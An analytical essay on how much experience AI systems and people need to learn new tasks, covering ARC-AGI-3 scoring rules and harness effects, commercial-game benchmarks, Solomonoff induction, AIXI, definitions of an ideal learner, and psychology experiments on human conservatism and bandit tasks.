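The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each tester tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game. The foundation paid testers $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they completed. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 people and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while the foundation's separate account of the data reports 458 people. Francois Chollet, who designed the benchmark, wrote in an online discussion that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed.

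A game qualified only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but a typical person can't solve them all. On the public games, testers completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35.

The foundation calculates a separate baseline for each level. It ranks everyone who completed the level by number of actions and uses the median, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. People who gave up earlier don't affect the baseline. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 objects that this guarantees a high human score, because the people who define 100% are the ones who succeeded. On a hard final level, the baseline may be the median of only two or three people, who are probably better at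 the game than most testers.

The choice of games favours people in another way. The foundation revised or rejected games that too few human testers could finish, but had no similar rule for games that AI systems could not finish.

### How action counts become a score

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model completes the level in a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

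A level that the model does not complete scores 0. Later levels count for more, so for a game with n levels

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where S₁ is the score for the first level, and so on. The game score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. A model that completes the first four levels of a five-level game gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however quickly it played. The final score is the average over all games.

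The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the value after capping it, which would allow a score of up to 132% for a level, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's current documentation both give the maximum as 115%.

The foundation changed two of these rules on 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Until then, the baseline was the second-best tester and the cap was 100%. With that baseline, one lucky early choice could set a standard that careful players couldn't reach. A player who beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100% because of the old cap. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. As of late November, the changelog listed no further scoring changes.

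In an invented level, someone who already knew the rules could win in 20 actions, and the human baseline is 40.

| Model's actions | Compared with the baseline | Actions beyond the necessary 20, compared with the person's | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 115% |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 80 | 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4 | 16% |
| 200 | 5 | 9 | 4% |
| More than 200 | unknown | unknown | 0% |

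The third column shows why the ratio of total actions can understate a difference in learning. Every player needs 20 actions to carry out the solution, so only the rest can be used to find out how the game works. At 100 actions, the model has used 2.5 times as many actions as the person in total, but four times as many beyond those 20. Some of the extra actions will be due to bad planning rather than exploration, so neither column measures learning alone.

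The last row is needed because the foundation, to save money, stops a model once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions. A model that would have needed six times the baseline gets the same zero as one that would never have finished. The test therefore can't measure an AI-to-human ratio above 5, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, so it could not have detected gaps like those of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

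An average score can't be converted back into a ratio either. Suppose two models both score 25%. One takes twice as many actions as the baseline on every level, so its ratio is 2. The other matches the baseline on a quarter of the games and completes no levels of the rest, so its ratio is 1 on that quarter and unknown on the others. Real models are more like the second. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

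### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at the March launch, scoring 0.50% under the revised rules. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, had an official score of 30.16%, according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and no later model seems to have scored higher.

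The foundation obtained these scores with its Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game's screens to the model and the model's choices back to the game. On the day it published the 62.7%, the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. The model and the games were the same in both cases, but the harnesses differed in how much the model could remember.

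### What the model can remember

Models such as Astra write out private reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but without that reasoning it had to work out the game again on every turn.

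The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, and each takes at least one character, so at most about 42 screens fit. On a long level, the model would no longer see the beginning by the time it reached the end.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation when it gets too long. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games, so Sol was much closer to the average tester than the slogan about 100% suggests.

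The Provider Adapter makes the same two changes. With it, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all six reasoning settings, compared with between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

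The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember their plans from one move to the next, and it gives the model no information about the games. Its higher score is therefore reasonable to use for comparing a model with people, but not for comparing it with another model's Standard score.

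Some other harnesses do contain help from people. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game tr87 without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without that harness. The foundation concluded that a model's score with a harness designed around particular games does little to predict how it will do on others. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI models, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness. Strands presumably used the public games, since the foundation has not released the others. The public games are easier than the ones used for the official score of 30.16%.

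Astra's action counts are a better measure of its sample efficiency than its score, because the caps on the score give a model that needs a tenth of the baseline's actions no more credit than one that needs nine-tenths. At its highest reasoning setting and with the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. That is an AI-to-human ratio of about 0.48, or −0.3 orders of magnitude.

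ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even on games the models could solve. Astra's notes suggest how it avoided this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own, then used them to work out sequences of actions. Some of the saving in actions may come from this planning rather than from discovering the rules in fewer actions.

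### Similar puzzles, unfamiliar pictures and long reasoning

A company could prepare a model for the test by generating thousands of similar games and training on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the mapping nor the benchmark. The foundation designed the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible.

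No one outside OpenAI knows how many such games Astra practised on. If it practised on many, the ratio of 0.48 for actions in new games would still be correct, but it would compare an expert in this type of puzzle with members of the public who had never seen one.

People have an advantage because they see the games as coloured pictures, while the models receive a grid of characters and have to find the objects in it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines how well systems score. The foundation disagrees, pointing out that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on tr87 with the same kind of input. That result shows the format doesn't make every game impossible, but a good harness may have made the objects easier to find. If perception was the main obstacle in March, the scores of 0.5% and below understated how well those models could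 learn rules.

Because only actions count toward the ratio, a model can reason at any length before each move without changing it. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, roughly 27 times the $12.78 or so that the foundation paid its testers per attempted game before bonuses. A person who finishes a game in eight minutes has no time to check every possible rule before each move, and might need fewer actions if given a day to think.

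The Next Web notes that Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning set to "none". That run cost $23,457, more than the run that scored 99.9%, so the model evidently did not save computation overall, and its high score may not mean that long reasoning hardly matters.

### Commercial games

Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, and his colleagues argue in a recent paper that people still learn unfamiliar commercial games much faster than AI systems do. They propose a test, described in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, in which a system would have to win each of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them, after about as much play as a person needs. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* puts that amount of play at perhaps tens of hours per game. Togelius and his colleagues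 write that the field is "nowhere near solving" this problem.

The figures in Popular Science only weakly support the claim about present models. They compare 4 million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, with less than ten hours for a person. The 4 million figure appears to come from Dubey and colleagues' 2018 agent, which started with random weights. Neither summary of the paper names a current model that the researchers tested.

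In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and AI systems had ten lives to learn each of ten new games. The median person solved nine. Agents that relied on a language model alone never completed more than one level of any game, and in seven games they completed none. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) tested seven leading models that can read images on 100 games based on the App Store and Steam charts. On most games, the best model scored less than 10% of the human average. This compares scores, not amounts of play, so it doesn't give an AI-to-human ratio.

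Togelius also updated an older game benchmark to test language models. In an NYU Tandon interview, *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he said that all the models failed. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which he co-wrote, presents a benchmark of this kind.

The two studies with numbers predate the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when the best models scored 0.5% on it, so they may be weak evidence about Astra. Newer models have completed some commercial games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone and won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. These successes count against the claim that language models almost always fail at new games, although FireRed is an old game with many published guides, Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel, and OpenAI doesn't compare the model's amount of play with a person's.

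Some evidence also suggests that models and people learn games in similar ways. In *Reason to Play*, Csaba, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared leading reasoning models with the recorded behaviour and brain activity of people who learned new video games in a brain scanner. They report that the models and people are aligned. A model could still need many more actions than a person to learn a game.

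Nobody seems to have tried the 100-game test with Astra or Claude Opus 5, so the claim is untested for the newest models. Commercial games are likely to be harder for them than ARC-AGI-3, because many require fast reactions and players often have to choose their own goals. Togelius and his colleagues also point out that well-designed games are tailored to human intuition. Developers watch people play and change whatever confuses them, which partly explains why people pick up commercial games quickly.

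### Learning that takes longer than a few minutes

The median successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took a person 8.1 minutes, whereas StarCraft professionals practise for thousands of hours. A model that learns a small puzzle from fewer actions than a person may have no way to keep improving over thousands of hours, because whatever it learns in context has to fit into its input or its summaries. The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless somebody has saved the notes.

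In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. Models played Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game, repeatedly and could learn from their mistakes, but Epoch AI found little evidence that they did. The test took place before Astra's release.

A model that doesn't improve with practice has an infinite AI-to-human ratio at any level above its starting level. So the same model can solve a short puzzle in half as many actions as a person but never play a harder game as well as a person does after a month of practice.

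## What an ideal learner means when computation is limited

The human-to-ideal ratio compares a person with the best possible learner, so it depends on how much computation that learner can use. The simplest choice is to allow unlimited computation. Mathematicians have defined such a learner exactly, but it is a poor standard for judging people. The practical ideal learner is the best possible learner that runs on limited hardware.

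### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is a method of predicting what comes next in a sequence of observations. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the field of algorithmic information theory, proposed it around 1964. It treats every computer program that could have produced the observations as a possible explanation and gives shorter programs more weight. It works as follows:

1. Write the observations so far as a string of zeros and ones.
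2. Choose a programming language that can express any program.
3. Find every program whose output begins with that string.
4. Give each program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that every extra bit halves the weight.
5. Add up the weights of the programs that print a 1 next, and divide by the total weight of the programs that print either a 0 or a 1 next. The result is the probability of a 1.
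6. When the next digit arrives, discard the programs that got it wrong and return to step 5.

Suppose the observations are 010101 and only two programs matter. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 15-bit program prints 010101 and then only ones. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next digit is 1, the learner rules out the shorter program.

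*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the method as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations and Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a thousand nines has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a random thousand-digit number has a high K because usually no program is much shorter than the number itself. For a source of observations that involves chance, K is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

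### The limit on its errors

According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published a first estimate of the method's errors 14 years after proposing it. For a sequence of zeros and ones from a source that a computer could simulate, the result is:

expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Both probabilities are that the next digit is 0, and the total covers the whole infinite sequence. K is the length of the shortest program for the source. The limit holds up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

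If K is 10,000, the program takes up 1,250 bytes, about as much as 200 words of text. The total squared error is then at most 0.3466 × 10,000, or about 3,466.

The proof is short for a source without any chance in it. The correct program starts with a weight of 2^(−K), and the method never discards it. Let a be the probability that the method gave to each digit that actually came next. Multiplying all these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence, which can't be lower than the correct program's weight. Taking logarithms gives

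total of −ln a ≤ K × ln 2

The squared error (1 − a)² is never more than half of −ln a, so the total squared error is at most half of K × ln 2. The same argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Whenever the method favours the wrong digit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, which at least halves the product. This can happen at most K times, or 10,000 times in this example, however long the sequence is.

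The limit doesn't show how soon the errors stop. A source could follow one rule for a billion digits and then switch to another, and the method might make most of its errors after the switch. The limit therefore gives no value for E_ideal, the amount of experience the ideal learner needs to reach a given level.

### AIXI

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that would have responded to its past actions with exactly the observations and rewards it received. It then compares all possible plans up to some time limit:

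score of a plan = sum over programs q of 2^(−length of q) × (total reward the plan would earn in q)

The agent takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, observes the result, discards the programs that predicted a different result, and plans again.

An agent may have to explore because its actions determine what it sees, whereas a predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted. In an example based on one of Hutter's, each of two buttons has a fixed penalty of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The agent has pressed the first button and found that its penalty is 2. The second button's expected penalty is 2.5, so an agent that considers only its next press will never try it. With ten presses left, staying with the first button gives a total penalty of 20. Trying the second button once and then using whichever has the lower penalty gives an average total of 18.25. AIXI plans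 ahead, so it tries the second button.

No agent can have a guarantee as strong as the error limit for prediction, because some actions can't be undone. If one of two doors leads to a lifetime of reward and the other to none, and nothing indicates which is which, even AIXI can only guess.

### Why unlimited computation is a poor standard

No computer can run either method exactly, because no general procedure can distinguish programs that take a very long time to print another digit from programs that never will. A computer can keep finding shorter programs that fit the observations, but in general it can't confirm that it has found the shortest.

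*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) mentions a search method by Leonid Levin as a way to approximate Solomonoff induction. Levin's search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits about 2^(−ℓ) of the available time. A 10-bit program gets roughly a thousandth of the time, and a 100-bit program gets less than 10⁻³⁰ of it. At 10,000 bits, the share is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, so the search would not find a program that long in any practical amount of time.

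A trained neural network might come close to the ideal with much less computation. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much error a small remaining gap can cause. They considered a predictor whose total prediction loss is within η bits of the ideal when averaged over all sources, with more weight on simple ones. Its extra squared error, averaged in the same way, is at most about η. On a single source, however, the extra error can reach about η × 2^K, which is roughly 10,000 when η = 0.01 and K = 20.

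Li and Teng proved that a predictor can do well on average and still fail on a particular source. They changed the ideal predictor so that, after one very unlikely opening sequence, it gives every digit a probability of 50% for a long time. This hardly affects its average result, but it ruins the predictions for a source that always begins with that sequence. Real models may never fail like this, but a good average result doesn't rule out such a failure on an unusual task.

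The results also depend on the programming language. For any string, there is a language in which its shortest program is one bit long, because the language has the string built in. Switching languages can raise K by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If that program is 5,000 bits long, K could rise from 10,000 to 15,000 and the error limit from 3,466 to 5,199. The extra error is negligible for a learner that makes trillions of predictions, but not for one that must master a game within a few hundred actions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends a "natural" language without such biases but says that no rigorous definition of one exists.

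Choosing the language therefore means choosing what the learner knows at the start. EMPA, a program that learned simple video games about as fast as people, uses a rule language in which about 125 bits are enough to specify a game. That lowers the error limit from 3,466 to 43.

Finally, the definition ignores how much computation the agent needs. Hutter discusses a salesman who wants the shortest route through a list of towns. An ideal agent that knew all the distances would give the right answer immediately, because the definition lets it compare every route without taking any time. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. Hutter calls such a solution unacceptable in practice because it doesn't make the problem any easier to solve.

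### Chess and StarCraft

A learner with unlimited computation could play chess perfectly from the rules alone, by following every line of play to its end and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. It would need no practice games, so E_ideal would be zero and the human-to-ideal ratio infinite. The ratio would be infinite both for a child who needed fifty games to beat her father and for a grandmaster who had played thousands, so it would not measure how well either of them learned.

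The ratio becomes finite if the learner has to discover the rules. Hutter describes how AIXI might do this over a series of games if it learned only whether it had won or lost. It would make many illegal moves at first and find out which were allowed. Then it would try to put off losing, and eventually it would win by luck or guess that the aim was checkmate. From then on it would beat every grandmaster. But this ratio would mostly measure how quickly people can work out the rules, which they normally learn by being told.

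Limiting the learner to real hardware doesn't solve the problem. Nobody can build a computer that plays perfect chess by checking every line, but AlphaZero reached a superhuman level within hours, starting from only the rules. If games a learner plays against itself under known rules count as computation, then E_ideal is zero at every level that people have reached, even on 2017 hardware. The AI-to-human ratios given earlier for AlphaZero count those games as experience, although the games contained no information that the program couldn't have calculated from the rules.

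StarCraft is different because players need facts that they can't work out by thinking, such as how far each unit can shoot, how fast it moves and how much damage it takes. Most of the map is also hidden during a match, so players have to send scouts to see what the opponent is building. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates this kind of uncertainty with poker. A player with three aces can calculate that an opponent with four diamonds will complete a flush about a quarter of the time when there is one card to come. But the player can't calculate whether the opponent has four diamonds, and can only give each possible hand a probability and adjust it as the betting continues.

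Facts like these set a minimum for E_ideal. Suppose StarCraft had 100 kinds of unit and building, a player saw 15 new ones in each ten-minute game, and one look at each was enough. Even an ideal learner would need seven games, or 70 minutes, to see them all. A professional's 10,000 hours are about 8,600 times as long. If professional play requires knowing all 100 kinds, then the human-to-ideal ratio at that level is at most about 3.9 orders of magnitude. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would also rule out a gap of eight orders of magnitude in experience.

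This minimum disappears if the learner starts with the game's program code. With unlimited computation, it could calculate a strategy that no opponent could beat more than half the time in an evenly matched game. It would still have to scout during each match, but it would need no practice games. So even in StarCraft, the ratio is undefined until someone specifies what the ideal learner knows at the start.

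### The practical ideal learner

If the practical ideal learner is the best procedure that buildable hardware could run, "best" has to mean best on average over many possible tasks. For any single game, the best procedure would be a program that already contained a winning strategy and needed no experience. Whoever defines the ideal therefore has to choose the procedure before knowing which task it will face:

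E_ideal(p) = the lowest average experience needed to reach p on tasks from D, among all procedures that hardware H can run

D is the range of tasks the learner might face, with a probability for each, and it represents what the learner knows at the start. A person could still do better than the ideal learner on a particular task by luck.

The definition leaves some settings open:

- Hardware. Limiting the learner to a brain's worth of computation shows how much people could gain from a better learning method alone. Allowing anything buildable is more useful for forecasting AI. It can only raise the human-to-ideal ratio or leave it unchanged, because the larger machine can run every procedure that the smaller one can. The time allowed for thinking also matters. Someone who plays one game an evening has a day to think about it, and a large computer could do far more thinking in that day than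 a brain could.

- Starting knowledge. For a comparison of learning methods, the ideal learner should know what an adult knows before taking up the game. Nobody can write that knowledge down completely, so any D is an approximation. If the ideal learner has also read every strategy guide, the ratio will include the value of the guides.

- Freedom to choose observations. Suppose a learner wants to find a weapon's exact range, which could be any of 1,024 distances. If it can choose where to test, it can halve the possibilities each time and finish in 10 tests. If the distances come up at random, it has to wait for the two on either side of the limit, which takes about 1,500 tests on average. That is a difference of 2.2 orders of magnitude between two learners that both reason perfectly.

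Nobody can calculate E_ideal for a complicated game, because that would require comparing every possible procedure. But any existing system gives an upper limit on it. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, so the human-to-ideal ratio there is at least about 2, unless Astra had better starting knowledge than the human testers.

### Other definitions of an ideal

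A Bayes-optimal player starts with the same range of possible tasks but has unlimited computation. After each observation, it updates the probability of every task and chooses the action with the best expected result, including the value of what it will learn. AIXI is such a player that considers every environment a computer could simulate. In small laboratory tasks, an ordinary computer can calculate optimal play, so hardware limits don't matter. This is why researchers use such tasks to measure how far people fall short of the ideal.

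A Bayes-optimal player usually tries to earn the most reward, which isn't the same as learning from the least experience. In the button example, a player with only two presses left would never try the second button, because it wouldn't have time to benefit from what it found.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined an ideal that accounts for limited computation. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. The standard applies to the whole program instead of to each decision, because a program that always searched for the perfect move could run out of time. Russell and Subramanian claimed that one can construct such programs and prove that they meet the standard. They also defined a weaker version, asymptotic bounded optimality, which roughly means that a program would match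 the best one if its machine were faster by some fixed factor.

| Ideal | What it might face | Computation | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | Any source a computer could simulate | Unlimited | Accurate predictions |
| AIXI | Any environment a computer could simulate | Unlimited | Most reward |
| Bayes-optimal player | A stated range of tasks | Unlimited | Usually most reward |
| Bounded-optimal program | A stated environment | One particular machine | Best results on that machine |
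| Practical ideal learner | A stated range of tasks | Buildable hardware | Least experience needed to reach a stated level |

A bounded-optimal program may use a lot of experience. If simulating a game takes little computation and thinking takes a lot, the best program for the machine might play millions of games. The practical ideal learner, by contrast, would use a month of computation to avoid playing one more game, if its time limit allowed.

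### How much a few observations could reveal

People have argued for years about how far such a learner could surpass humans. The best-known argument for a very large gap is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim one at a time, about one a second, in a pattern that forms a binary message. The digits fall into groups of 32, and the message roughly repeats itself from digit 16,385, which suggests rows of 512 groups. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when 4,194,304 digits have arrived.

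Scientists study this first grid for ten years before a second arrives. To guard against theories that merely fit the known data, they show talented students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. One surviving theory is that the grid is an image of objects in a space with five dimensions. The second grid shows small movements, and the third shows acceleration. From the fifth grid on, almost everything looks as expected. The grids are successive frames from the world of much slower beings, who sent them. People eventually understand that world well enough to take control of it, which takes half a billion years for them but only three days for the senders.

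Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in what he observed. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit, since one bit of observation can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he thinks this limit is far beyond anything in the story, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to it.

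Three uncompressed frames of 640 × 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits, more than enough to pick out a law that takes 10,000 bits to write down. But most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, examines what the frames could reveal. Two frames of a turning apple might suggest a solid object in three dimensions, and a third might suggest acceleration. But the attraction between two apples half a metre apart is less than a billionth of the force of a gentle breeze, so a video would suggest that apples don't attract each other. Measuring such a weak attraction took a 160-kilogram ball and apparatus built for the purpose. The physicist's pictures of an apple and grass were computer graphics that simulated neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity.

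Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration after three frames. These points refute the claim that the frames would make it probable. His claim is trivially true of Solomonoff induction, which always considers every hypothesis a computer could calculate. If general relativity takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simpler rule that fits the frames equally well, it is still considered, but with about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the simpler rule's weight. The claim is much stronger for a learner with limited hardware, which can examine only a few hypotheses and would have to think of general relativity early.

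### Whether inferences have to be built in order

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked on AI at Amazon and Google Brain, is the most direct reply about limited hardware. The essay distinguishes between what follows from some data and what a learner can actually infer. For example, a page of text encrypted with a 128-bit key normally has only one readable solution, so the data determine the answer. But trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys at a billion billion a second would take more than ten trillion years.

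According to the essay, learners have to build inferences one after another. Someone who hasn't learned to multiply can't learn to calculate powers, and a child who has memorised the multiplication table can skip the repeated additions. A learner can skip steps only by using knowledge it already has, which must come from earlier learning, evolution or a designer. The writer concludes that training an AI system will always be slow and take a lot of data.

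The conclusion about time follows more easily than the conclusion about data. A long chain of inferences takes many steps of computation, but a learner can do them all with the same few observations, as the scientists in the story did for ten years after each grid. A reader asked whether a learner could play millions of games of Go against itself while studying the three frames. The writer agreed that it could and said this counted as a lot of processing. The games would require more computation but leave the amount of experience unchanged.

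Learning may also take less computation than the hardest problems suggest. Finding the shortest route through many towns can be extremely slow, but programs can quickly find a route through millions of towns that is very probably no more than 2–3% longer than the shortest. The essay concedes that hard problems of this kind don't prove that learning has similar limits, and that discovering gravity might take only a modest number of steps.

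The two arguments also differ in what the learner knows at the start. The people in *That Alien Message* already have advanced mathematics and physics, and they have decades to think. Yudkowsky's claim about the webcam also holds only if the frames contain some evidence about the law and the learner has the concepts and time to formulate it. The reply is strongest against a learner that starts with no knowledge, such as a network with random weights.

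The practical ideal learner starts with a person's knowledge, so it doesn't have to repeat most of the steps that are necessary according to the reply. Its remaining limits are the time its hardware needs to make new inferences and the facts it hasn't yet observed. It could therefore need far less experience than a person where people overlook most of what their observations imply, as Yudkowsky thinks physicists do. But it would have to wait, as a person does, for facts that haven't appeared yet, such as those about a StarCraft unit it hasn't seen.

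## Measuring how far people fall short of the ideal

Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared people's performance with the best possible on tasks small enough for a computer to solve exactly. People have usually needed between 1.1 and 10 times as much evidence as an ideal learner.

### Two bags of poker chips

Many early experiments used bags of poker chips. In a typical version, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips from it one at a time, puts each one back, and asks how likely the bag is to be the mostly red one.

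Bayes's theorem gives the right answer. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, so each red chip multiplies the odds on that bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. After 8 red and 4 blue chips, there are four more reds than blues:

odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1, or a probability of 97%

People typically answer 70–80%. They change their minds in the right direction but not by enough, which psychologists call conservatism. Ward Edwards estimated in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968) that people need two to five observations to revise their opinion as much as they should after one.

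The typical answers fit this estimate. An answer of 70% means odds of 7/3, which one extra red chip would justify. People who gave this answer had seen four extra reds, so they needed four observations where an ideal learner would need one. An answer of 80% means odds of 4, which ln 4 / ln (7/3) ≈ 1.6 extra reds would justify, so people who gave it needed about 2.4 observations for each one an ideal learner would need.

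However, this measures confidence. If people only have to name the more likely bag, they should go by the colour that has come up more often. A conservative person will do this as well as an ideal learner using Bayes's theorem, so the human-to-ideal ratio on that test is 1.

Conservatism does make people use more experience when they decide for themselves how much evidence to collect. Suppose a person and an ideal learner both stop drawing once they are 97% sure, and the person needs three observations to gain as much confidence as the ideal learner gains from one. The ideal learner stops when one colour is ahead by four chips, after about 9 draws on average. The person waits until one colour is ahead by twelve, which takes about 30 draws. The person then names the wrong bag only once in 26,000 times, compared with once in 31 for the ideal learner, but is still only 97% sure of being right.

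Amos Tversky and Edwards found a larger excess of observation in 1966. On each of 1,000 trials, people could either watch which of two lights came on or bet on one without seeing the result. They watched about ten times as often as they should have, and they spread their watching over the whole experiment, although it would have been most useful at the start. They also kept betting on both lights instead of always choosing the more frequent one, a mistake that more evidence would not have corrected.

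Edwards thought the main cause of conservatism was that people understand each observation correctly but are bad at combining several. If so, a person with pencil and paper might need no more chips than the ideal learner. The effect also depends on the task. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people were less conservative when each observation was weaker evidence. In some other tasks, especially those with several uncertain steps, people draw conclusions that are too extreme. The ratio would then be less than 1, but only because overconfident people reach a given level of confidence on less evidence than the ideal learner.

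### Predictions about everyday things

People's judgements can look much better when the questions are about familiar things. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 students questions such as how much a film that had earned $10 million so far would earn in total. Each student made one prediction about each of five quantities.

To find the best answer, the researchers started with the real distribution of totals, p(T). They assumed that a person is equally likely to come across a film, a life or a reign at any point in its course. The probability of a total T, given that it has reached t so far, is then proportional to

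p(T) × 1/T, for T of at least t

The best guess is the median of this distribution, and it depends on t differently for different quantities. The best guess for a film's total earnings is about 1.5 times what it has earned so far, so a film that has earned $40 million would be expected to earn $60 million in total. The same rule doesn't work for life spans, because it would predict that a 75-year-old will live to 112. The best guess for an 18-year-old's life span is about 75 years, while a 96-year-old probably has only a little longer to live.

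The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for life spans, film earnings, film lengths, poem lengths and the terms of U.S. representatives. Their predictions for the reigns of pharaohs were too high. The ideal prediction adds about 6.5 years to the reign so far. But another group of students believed that a typical reign lasted 30 years, and someone who believes this should add 12.4 years. That matches what the first group predicted, so they reasoned well from a mistaken belief about how long pharaohs reigned.

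These results don't give a human-to-ideal ratio, because nobody counted how many films or poems the students had come across. A student might have needed a thousand films to learn the distribution, and an ideal learner only fifty. Each median also combines the answers of about 25 to 40 students. A reply, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, argues that the group could be this accurate even if each student relied on only two remembered examples. Different students would remember different examples, and many of their errors would cancel out.

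### Choosing between slot machines

In the tasks so far, people mostly judged evidence they were given, but in a bandit task they also choose what to observe. The player has a fixed number of turns on several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, and has to balance trying new machines against using the best one found so far.

Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2009), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, tested 451 people on games with four machines and 15 turns. A computer can find the best policy by working backwards. On the last turn, it chooses the machine with the highest expected reward. On the turn before, it chooses the machine with the highest expected total over the last two turns, and so on back to the first turn. A game of this size has only 35,876 situations.

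The best choice depends on what the player assumes about slot machines in general. If a machine has paid out s times and failed f times, its estimated chance of paying out is

(s + α) / (s + f + α + β)

Here α and β are the numbers of imaginary earlier successes and failures that represent the player's starting knowledge. Suppose two turns remain. Machine A is untried, B has one success and one failure, C has two successes and three failures, and D has failed once. The best choice is A if α = β = 1, B if α = 1 and β = 3, and C if α = 1 and β = 9. A player who chooses B may therefore be playing perfectly on slightly pessimistic assumptions.

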